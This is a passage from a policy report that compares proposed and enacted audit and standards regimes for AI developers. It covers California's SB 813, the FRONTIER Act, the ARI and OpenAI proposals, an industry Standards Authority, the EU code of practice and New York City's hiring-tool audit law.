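The June version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards for AI audits, a minimum set for compliance with state law and an advanced set for systems that go well beyond it. Companies that develop or use AI would have had two of the seven seats. The enacted version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission and no state-written safety standards. A state agency will designate independent verification organisations, and it has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria and application requirements. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent and independent.

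The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations had opposed an auditor bill, AB 1405, partly on the ground that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards. The Chamber then opposed the commission that would have written such standards. It argued that seven people could not master every field in which companies use AI, whereas established standards organisations convene thousands of experts. It also complained that the bill did not say whether the standards would go through the state's usual public notice and comment procedure. These positions are consistent, and the complaint about procedure was fair. The Chamber's opposition does not prove that it caused the change, but California will have approved auditors without a public standard for them to apply.

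Under the enacted law, the assessed company may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The law does not require anyone to hire a verifier, but a developer may still want to, because a court hearing a claim that its system caused harm can treat a completed audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law the first framework of its kind in the country.

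AB 1405, the companion law, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and then bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not seek a job with the audited company while working on the audit. An earlier version would have barred the auditor from accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards. The digest of the enacted version includes only the restriction during the audit.

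### Federal bills that add adequacy

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee's summary, large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year to check whether they comply with the Act and whether their frameworks are adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, would license the verifiers and write guidelines and voluntary standards.

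The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Obernolte, spells out how an adequacy audit would work. The 22 July text classifies developers by their size over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, would need a yearly adherence audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, would also need a licensed verifier to assess the adequacy of its framework, governance and safeguards at least every six months, including for models it uses only internally.

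The first of two outside standards would be a set of minimum requirements for all frameworks, which the Commerce Department would issue and review every year. The requirements would have to cover each subject in the bill, including how a developer identifies its risk thresholds. The bill would let the department either set the thresholds itself or merely require every framework to contain some, so how strict the requirements are would depend largely on a later rule.

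The second standard is the FRONTIER Act's test for very large developers, which verifiers apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of both into account. On a simple reading, this test sets no upper limit on risk. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm has an expected harm of $100 million a year. If the developer expects $10 billion in annual benefits, the model passes. It would still pass if the catastrophe were 50 times as likely, which would raise the expected harm to $5 billion a year. The aviation limit on catastrophic failures, by contrast, applies no matter how profitable the route is. The FRONTIER Act's test would also give developers a reason to forecast large benefits, which are at least as hard to check as the risks.

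Verifiers would propose their own benchmarks and methods, as in California, but the Commerce Department would have to find every part of the plan adequate before granting a licence. The department would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models proved insufficiently safe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The developer would still choose among licensed verifiers, and could pick the one whose methods suited it best.

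A developer could amend its framework at any time without permission. It would have 30 days to publish a justification after a significant change, so a developer that raised its limit on 10 March could wait until 9 April to explain why. The government might learn of a very large developer's change sooner, because if new information convinced the verifier that its earlier finding of adequacy no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to report this to the developer and the government.

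The developer would then have seven days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to say whether the response was good enough. Later regulations would determine when a correction became compulsory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, but not lower them, so the department's changes could only reduce the number of developers covered. Rising costs and larger training runs would justify some increases. But developers are also learning to get more capability from less computation, which can make the existing computation threshold too high, and lowering it would take a new act of Congress.

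### A minimum that cannot fall

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have a federal regulator write minimum standards for every framework and update them on a fixed cycle. Developers would contribute evidence, but "input is different from authorship", and the regulator would make the final decision. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next cycle.

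The statute would specify five areas of risk, so the regulator could not drop any of them. They are weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and systems that escape human control. A developer could revise its own framework but could not go below the current minimum. In the hypothetical, the March revision would be valid only if the federal minimum was 70 or higher.

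ARI would allow the regulator to relax a technical requirement when safety research improved, as long as the public's safety margin stayed the same. This exception is sensible, since a better safeguard may make an older one redundant. But somebody has to judge whether the margin is unchanged, and companies would probably concentrate their arguments on that judgment. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would give legislators a chance to repair a bad law but also let opponents of a strict one plan a campaign against renewal.

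The government would carry out all examinations at first, because ARI thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists. If one emerged, each developer would face two examiners in each area of risk, one it chose and one from the government. In a final phase, the second examiner could be a private verifier assigned by the government. The regulator would run a fund that collected fees from developers and paid the verifiers. Private verifiers could take over some of the work of checking whether developers followed their frameworks, but the government would always decide whether a framework was adequate.

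ARI and the FRONTIER Act also differ on verifiers' liability for bad examinations. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. ARI would allow limited protection while the government examined the same area, and would withdraw it once the public relied mainly on the private verifier's work.

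### An evaluator that could not block a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) also proposes annual independent audits of large developers. The audits would cover compliance with federal safety requirements, including how each developer carries out its own framework. OpenAI would add common audit standards, and it describes the three state laws as a foundation for federal legislation and "not its endpoint".

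Its main addition is a compulsory test by CAISI of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block the release. It would have to finish by a legal deadline, and if it ran out of time, staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, examines the proposal clause by clause. Khan argues that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate, and that the deadline weakens it most when it has the most work. Someone could weaken the test by keeping CAISI short of staff, without changing the threshold. Khan suggests funding CAISI to match its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline.

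Khan also sees merit in the proposal. It would avoid making one government office the censor of every release, which she considers a legitimate aim, and it would require developers to publish CAISI's findings and their own response. OpenAI wants to preserve liability for severe harm as well. Public criticism and lawsuits can discipline a company for many kinds of failure, but they come too late for a catastrophe, which Khan calls the weakest point of the design.

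OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the comprehensive federal system is in place. Khan warns about the timing, because Congress can cancel a state law in a day, while CAISI may need years to develop its methods. If the state laws lapsed when the federal system had been enacted but was not yet operating, developers would be subject to no working oversight from either for a time.

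Anthropic took a different position eight days later. In an essay that the Assembly committee quotes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of computation for four dangers, and that the government block or reverse the release of models that failed to meet high standards of safety. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would have an outside evaluator publish a review of each developer's risk report, including its own view of the level of risk and of any redactions. The evaluator could disagree with the developer's conclusions, so it would do more than check whether the developer followed its own framework. But to reject a framework as inadequate, it would need the high standards that Amodei mentions, which someone would still have to write.

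### The laws and proposals compared

| Law or proposal | What the audit tests | Who writes the standard | Who may amend the framework, and how fast | Who selects and pays the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No compulsory independent audit | The developer, within the law's requirements | The developer | Not applicable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Adherence, yearly from 2028 | The developer, on subjects listed in the law | The developer, at least once a year | The developer |
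| California SB 813 | Risk assessment, voluntary | The verifier proposes its methods and the state judges its competence | No rule | Whoever commissions the audit; the assessed company may pay |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Adherence, yearly | The developer, above minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department | The developer, at any time; justification up to 30 days later | The developer |
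| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Adequacy as well, at least every six months | Congress sets the test; verifiers propose methods for the department to approve | The developer, on the same terms | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
| ARI blueprint | Adherence and adequacy | The federal regulator, which cannot reduce the safety margin | The developer, but not below the federal minimum | The government at first; later the developer and the government each choose one, with fees paid through a public fund |
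| OpenAI blueprint | Adherence, yearly, plus a federal test before release | The developer writes the framework; CAISI develops test methods with developers and others | The developer; no limit proposed | The developer for the audit; CAISI runs the release test |

None of these texts requires a developer to get an outsider's consent before amending its framework. ARI's blueprint comes closest, because an amendment that fell below the federal minimum would breach the law. The FRONTIER Act could have a similar effect if the Commerce Department wrote numerical limits into its minimum requirements.

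### The case for adherence audits, and the reply

Adherence audits can start before good standards exist. According to Khan, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control over an AI system or progress towards AI that improves itself. Even a simpler term can take years to define. Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not agreed on which incidents companies must report. A legislature that insisted on sound standards first might have no audits for the rest of the decade. Illinois could set a date for audits because its auditors will start from documents that developers already publish.

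Adherence audits also make promises enforceable. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, and outsiders learned of it because Anthropic chose to tell them. An auditor with access to internal records could discover such a lapse without being told by the company, and would have to describe any serious breach in a signed report. Adherence audits would also train auditors and show which promises are too vague to check. A later system for auditing adequacy would need both the trained auditors and that knowledge.

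The laws penalize a developer for breaking the promises in its framework, but not for making weak ones. A developer that promises to "consider" extra security can hardly violate its framework, whereas one that promises the security by a certain date can. Stricter enforcement therefore gives developers a stronger incentive to commit to less. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed its unconditional promise to pause. An adherence audit under the new version could check whether Anthropic had published its risk reports on time, but could no longer hold it to that promise. There is no sign that Anthropic made the change to avoid legal penalties.

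People who read the summary of an adherence audit can also mistake "substantially complied" for a verdict on safety, although a company could receive the same finding under a strict framework or an empty one. Khan observes of OpenAI's version that an audit of compliance with a company's own framework does not establish whether the company's public reports are complete or its redactions justified.

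No one can yet measure how strong these effects will be, because the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. The argument for starting with adherence to developers' own frameworks is persuasive as long as lawmakers add outside minimums as the measures become available. Model security could come first, since RAND has already defined five security levels by how capable an attacker each should withstand. A regulator could require one of those levels now and leave loss of control to the developers' frameworks until an accepted test exists.

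## Standards written by or with AI companies: the planned US standards body and the EU code of practice

An adequacy audit needs a standard from outside the audited company, but many of the people who know how to test the most capable AI models work for the companies that build them. Regulators may write tests that don't work if they exclude those companies, or end up with tests that are easy to pass if they rely on them. In the United States, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write common standards through a body of their own. The EU had independent experts draft a code of practice and let the companies take part in the drafting.

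### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay on how to test frontier models, the most capable ones. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive specialists and a great deal of computing power.

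The body would control the scope of its own rules. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose, and models below them would be exempt. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests had met that condition, a decision that would determine how long the system stayed voluntary.

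The developers would also help write the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to build its own held-out tests later, which developers would not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass. He suggests updating the tests about every quarter at first and replacing those that have become too easy. Frequent updates make sense when models improve this fast, but each one would give the developers another chance to argue for tests that suit them better.

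The essay describes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In his interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis went further and described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He wanted the body to answer to the US government and hoped it would be working before the end of the year.

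The companies had practical reasons to want settled rules. Axios reports that in June an export-control order froze Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to government-vetted partners. A company in either position could sincerely prefer a strict but predictable test to an improvised ban.

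Other chief executives wanted a different final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with two others. Dario Amodei called for a federal agency that would have the power to block releases from the start, and Sam Altman called for a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### How FINRA works

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes FINRA as a self-regulatory organisation that the industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally must join. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its board has more public governors than industry governors.

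The SEC's power over FINRA's rules comes from the Securities Exchange Act. To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some routine changes take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also add to or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative, and it hears appeals against FINRA's disciplinary decisions. The brokers' own organisation can therefore propose a looser rule, but a government agency can stop it.

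Despite that arrangement, critics still complain that FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. In *A FINRA for AI?*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who said that some larger brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than the staff and systems they would need to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, although SLCG's own analysis of public records identified at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it is not neutral, but its bias would not easily explain why FINRA labeled no firms.

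Both complaints concern what happened after the rules were written. FINRA had a threshold for risky firms but never made the finding needed to apply it, and its penalties were too small to change behaviour. An outside veto over rules protects a threshold's scope, measure and value, but does much less to make the organisation apply the rules.

### From a supervised body to a private one

For a few weeks, the United States looked likely to copy FINRA, including its supervision by the SEC. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an AI standards body under the SEC. The SEC was chosen because it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

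The plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language account, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

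*Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, published by The Information, dates the three companies' discussions to before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body and said the idea came from Hassabis, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

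On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The report cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Stan notes that The Next Web had not verified it independently. A working group was still discussing who might run the authority and had not yet approached some of the people on its list. The authority is best treated as a plan until one of the three companies confirms a launch.

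| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule its standards | The SEC | The federal government, by means not specified | Nobody outside the industry |
| Who sits on the board | More public than industry governors | An independent majority | Undecided |
| Who has to take part | Brokerage firms that deal with the public | Nobody at first, later every developer of a frontier model | Membership rules undecided |
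| What happens to a firm that fails | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Once the tests are compulsory, no US deployment | Powers not set out |

The authority would support outside testing of models before release, certify independent auditors, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, or how to divide the work with CAISI, the federal AI testing body. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though their models could come under the standards later if they reached the threshold defined by benchmarks the authority would write.

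Certification could matter more than any single test, because it would let the founding companies influence who may audit them. Suppose one auditor insists on seeing unredacted records and another accepts summaries. If the rules certify both, each developer can hire the second, and if they require experience that only a few firms have, they could exclude the first. The working group seems to have wanted people with some independence, since the candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, the evaluator that disputed Anthropic's finding on automated research. But if she took the role and METR sought certification, she would be advising the body that certifies her own organization.

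### What an outside veto prevents

Suppose the authority requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and its members' next models are on track to solve about 60. One member proposes raising the threshold to 65, arguing that the tasks have become unrealistically easy.

Under an arrangement like FINRA's, the authority would have to file the change with an agency, which would publish it. Security researchers could object, rival companies could produce their own data, and the agency could reject the change. If 50 had itself become too lenient, the agency could lower the limit without waiting for the members to suggest it.

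A private authority could decide by a board vote whether to raise the limit to 65. It might consult outsiders and publish its reasons, and a board with a real independent majority might well reject the change. But the members could also change those procedures, since no law would set them. If the limit were raised, a model scoring 60 would pass every certified audit.

A common standard also prevents outsiders from comparing developers' thresholds, as they can now. If one developer's framework requires extra safeguards at 50 tasks and another's at 65, a journalist or legislator can ask the second developer why its threshold is higher. Once all the developers use 65, that threshold looks like the consensus of the field.

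The same feature is the best argument for having a common body. Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited competitors' conduct as a reason to relax their own rules. That reason would be much weaker if all the leading developers had to meet the same limit. A moderately lax limit that binds them all could leave the public safer than stricter limits that each company sets for itself and can abandon. This depends on the limit being binding in practice, and Stan reports that the authority's enforcement powers are still unspecified.

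### Supporters and critics

Those who favour self-regulation point to problems at CAISI, the alternative. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months in the job. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. That decision guarded against one kind of industry influence, but CAISI lost someone who knew how a leading developer works. According to 李, some members of the authority's working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models.

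The other attraction is speed, since a body that can replace a benchmark every quarter could keep up with new models, which Congress cannot do. Industry fees would also spare taxpayers the cost. Kahn's list of supporters includes Microsoft's Satya Nadella and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks has generally opposed technology regulation but thought such a body better than direct government control.

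None of these arguments requires giving the companies the final say. Their expertise is a reason to consult them, and weak government capacity is a reason to let somebody else run the tests. The SEC does not inspect every brokerage itself, but it can still reject a FINRA rule. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* applies the same principle to any federal framework: "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". A supervising agency would still need enough technical staff to know when to reject a proposed standard, and the turmoil at CAISI makes that less certain.

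Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, accepted that there are practical reasons to start with a voluntary system. He told Fortune that such a system needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis's essay lists steps toward a mandatory system in order but gives no dates, and the September plan has no reported route to one.

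Other critics fear that the standards would hurt competitors. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep rivals out. 李 reports a similar worry within the industry about open-source developers, who might have to meet standards they had little chance to shape.

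The charges that the standards would be too lax and too burdensome could both be true. An authority might demand months of documentation and costly certified auditors, which large companies can easily afford, and still set its limits on dangerous capabilities above anything its founding members expect to build soon. Small competitors would then face the cost, and the public would get little protection. To detect this, an observer would have to measure compliance costs separately from how often the standard makes a founding member change its plans.

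### The White House Accord

Five days after the report on the Standards Authority, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* summarises the accord's four voluntary commitments. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment through internal controls, set up an internal team to oversee those controls, have an outside party independently assess these practices, and name an independent board committee to receive both the internal and external reports.

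So the outside party would examine controls that the company designed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that officials and signatories agreed on when they met on 3 December. The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put "minimum internal standards" for their controls in place, and aim to have the board committee meet by then.

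An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. This could be useful if the auditor comments on the drafts and the company listens. But the company could also learn from the auditor what its present controls can pass before it writes its minimum standards. In either case the word "minimum" is misleading, because the company itself decides how low the standards are.

The Accord's most important sentence may be the one saying that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" for safety. Competitors who agree to slow down or withhold products can break antitrust law, and the Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the pace of improvement. Amodei had said the government would need to grant a narrow waiver. The newsletter suggests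 the Accord could work as one in practice. If so, the government would have made it easier for the companies to write common standards while keeping no power to reject them.

The text says it may make sense over time to turn these steps into laws or regulations. *United States*, Tam's survey of the rules for developers, notes that at the end of November the federal approach was still largely voluntary and the bills in Congress that would require independent audits had not become law.

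### A limit the developers would agree among themselves

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that competing AI developers agree on common capability limits, measured partly by perplexity. They would commit not to cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach "a certain concrete milestone", according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

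Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the agreed limit would be a level that no developer would go below.

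The proposal has an advantage over thresholds that depend on judgement, like Anthropic's for automated research. Anyone with access to the model can calculate its perplexity on an agreed text. The score also changes fairly smoothly as training proceeds, so a developer would have warning before it reached the limit.

Opportunities to influence the standard would mostly shift to how the measure is defined. The same model will have a lower perplexity on repetitive computer code than on poetry, so the choice of text partly determines when a model reaches the limit. Models from different companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their scores can't be compared without a correction. A model can also gain dangerous skills in the later stages of training, through trial and reward, without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki allows for this by adding "other measurements",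 which somebody would have to specify.

The milestone in understanding that lifts the limit for everyone would be a second threshold. A company that had reached the limit and wanted to continue would have as much reason to argue for an easy milestone as for a generous limit. If an outside body set both in advance, much of that temptation would be removed.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, broadly those of large-scale harm, but doesn't state how much risk is acceptable. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show this by other adequate means.

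Thirteen independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including companies, academics and civil society groups, but not all on equal terms. Article 56 of the Act lets the AI Office invite model providers to participate in drawing up codes, whereas civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process". The providers also had their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting.

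In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said the workshops gave providers privileged access. The official reason for the workshops was that the code is addressed mainly to providers. That is a good reason to ask them whether a test is feasible or how long a report takes to write, but a weaker reason to give them extra time with the drafters on how much risk to allow, since that also affects the public.

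The code's scope narrowed during drafting. The third draft, of March 2025, dropped large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess, though signatories might still have to consider it. This made the code less demanding for providers, but that alone does not show whether they caused the change. Some of the experts may have thought that the code should concentrate on catastrophic harm.

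In the code's final text, every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each, the signatory generally defines its own risk tiers. The tiers have to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one has to lie above what the model has reached. The signatory must allow a safety margin and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. So the code prescribes the form of the threshold, but the company chooses the value and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

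The code does limit that freedom. Signatories must give the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model. They must generally also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

The AI Office does not have to approve a company's tiers before a release, but the Act gives the Commission strong powers afterwards. The Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model. If it has serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, it can require the provider to add safeguards, and it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

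The planned Standards Authority would have no equivalent powers. But the Commission would have to use its powers without a number of its own. If a provider set its tier at 65 hacking tasks and the Commission thought 50 was right, the provider could reply that its tier was measurable, based on capabilities and above the model's score, as the code requires. The Commission would then have to prove the provider's judgement wrong while knowing less about the model than the provider does.

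Formal technical standards could eventually supply firmer requirements, and under the AI Act a provider that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, is responsible for the Act's standards, though its main task concerns high-risk uses such as hiring tools. Experts join through national standards bodies, and a large company can pay an employee to attend years of meetings much more easily than a charity can. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that date.

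For the most capable models, slow committees are only part of the difficulty. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) finds considerable ambiguity about what should be standardised for advanced AI, when, and by whom. The delay favours signatories, because until a recognised standard exists, they keep measuring their models against tiers they wrote themselves.

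## Algorithm audits already in operation: New York hiring tools and large platforms in the EU

New York City law already requires outside audits of software that screens job applicants, and EU law requires them for the largest online platforms and search engines. The New York law prescribes the calculation but sets no result that a tool has to reach. The EU law requires an auditor to judge whether a platform has met its duties, but does not specify how to measure the risks those duties concern.

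### A measure without a pass mark

New York's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, took effect in July 2023. Employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how to calculate the bias measures. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6.

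Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring process may be discriminating and deserves investigation, though it does not prove discrimination. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to New York City's Local Law 144, points out that the law sets neither this limit nor any other. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and may keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a rejected applicant could cite the published figure in a lawsuit.

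The law's only threshold determines when an audit is required, and it depends on the definition of a covered tool. The city narrowed that definition while writing its rules.

### How the definition narrowed

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An earlier proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. In September 2022, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* defined the phrase so that the law would apply if an employer relied on the tool's output alone, gave it more weight than any other criterion, or used it to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached in another way.

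The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022), a US nonprofit, complained that this draft covered less than the statute did, and Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* made a similar objection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) wanted the draft to cover even less, and asked the city to delete the "overrule or modify" test or, failing that, to delete or explain the words "or modify".

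In December DCWP removed the two words from the definition. Its second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) says that public comments had led it to change the definition "to ensure it is focused". Workday, which sells human-resources software, praised the new definition in its *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023) and asked the city to keep it. CDT (2023) called the change "a loophole that could swallow the law", because an employer could describe the tool's output as a recommendation that a human then rubber-stamps. The final rule of April 2023 kept the narrower wording.

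Suppose a recruiter ranks an applicant third after reading her application, and the software's score moves her down to eighth. The September draft would have required an audit because the employer used the tool to modify a conclusion. Under the final rule, the employer can argue that no audit is needed because the score adjusted the recruiter's ranking without overruling it.

The weighting test also gives employers much control over whether they need an audit. A company that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each needs an audit, but a company that uses the same software and weights all three equally does not.

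This is better evidence of industry influence than most of the AI cases, because the Chamber asked the city to remove two specific words and the city removed them. But the city did not say whose comments had persuaded it, and others may have asked for the same change. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports lobbying by major employers and vendors, and quotes an interviewee who blamed a "quite heavy lobby" for the narrower scope. The interviewee's company offered a "pre-audit" service, so it would have gained customers from a broader law.

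Groves also notes that an early version of the law placed the duty to audit on the vendors that build the tools, but the final law places it on the employers who use them. According to *Null Compliance*, this is because the city can regulate employers within its jurisdiction but not software companies based elsewhere. This makes audits harder because employers and their auditors usually don't have access to the vendor's training data.

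### What the city refused, and a useful correction

The city turned down many industry requests. Workday asked the city to let employers use internal auditors, arguing that outside AI auditors had no professional body to set criteria or police misconduct. The city instead barred auditors who worked for or had a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The final rule also broadened the definition of machine learning by dropping a condition about how developers refine their models.

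Employers also improved the measure. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting or rejecting them, the first draft compared groups' average scores. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, explained the flaw in a letter reproduced in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. If one group averages 50 and another 44, the ratio is 0.88 regardless of how widely the scores vary. That six-point gap is small if the standard deviation is 24, because the groups largely overlap, but it separates them sharply if the standard deviation is 6.

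The city replaced the average with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and their scores follow bell curves, which puts the overall median at 47. With a standard deviation of 24, about 55% of the higher-scoring group and 45% of the lower-scoring group exceed the median, and the impact ratio is 0.82. With a standard deviation of 6, the shares are about 69% and 31%, and the ratio is 0.45. The old formula would have given both tools 0.88. The change, which followed an objection from an employers' group, therefore makes some tools look considerably worse.

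Holistic AI, an auditing company, warned that the new measure could be misleading when scores cluster around two values, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. If half of group A scores 95 and half scores 10, while half of group B scores 55 and half scores 40, then half of each group exceeds the overall median and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But an employer that interviews only applicants with scores above 90 would interview nobody from group B.

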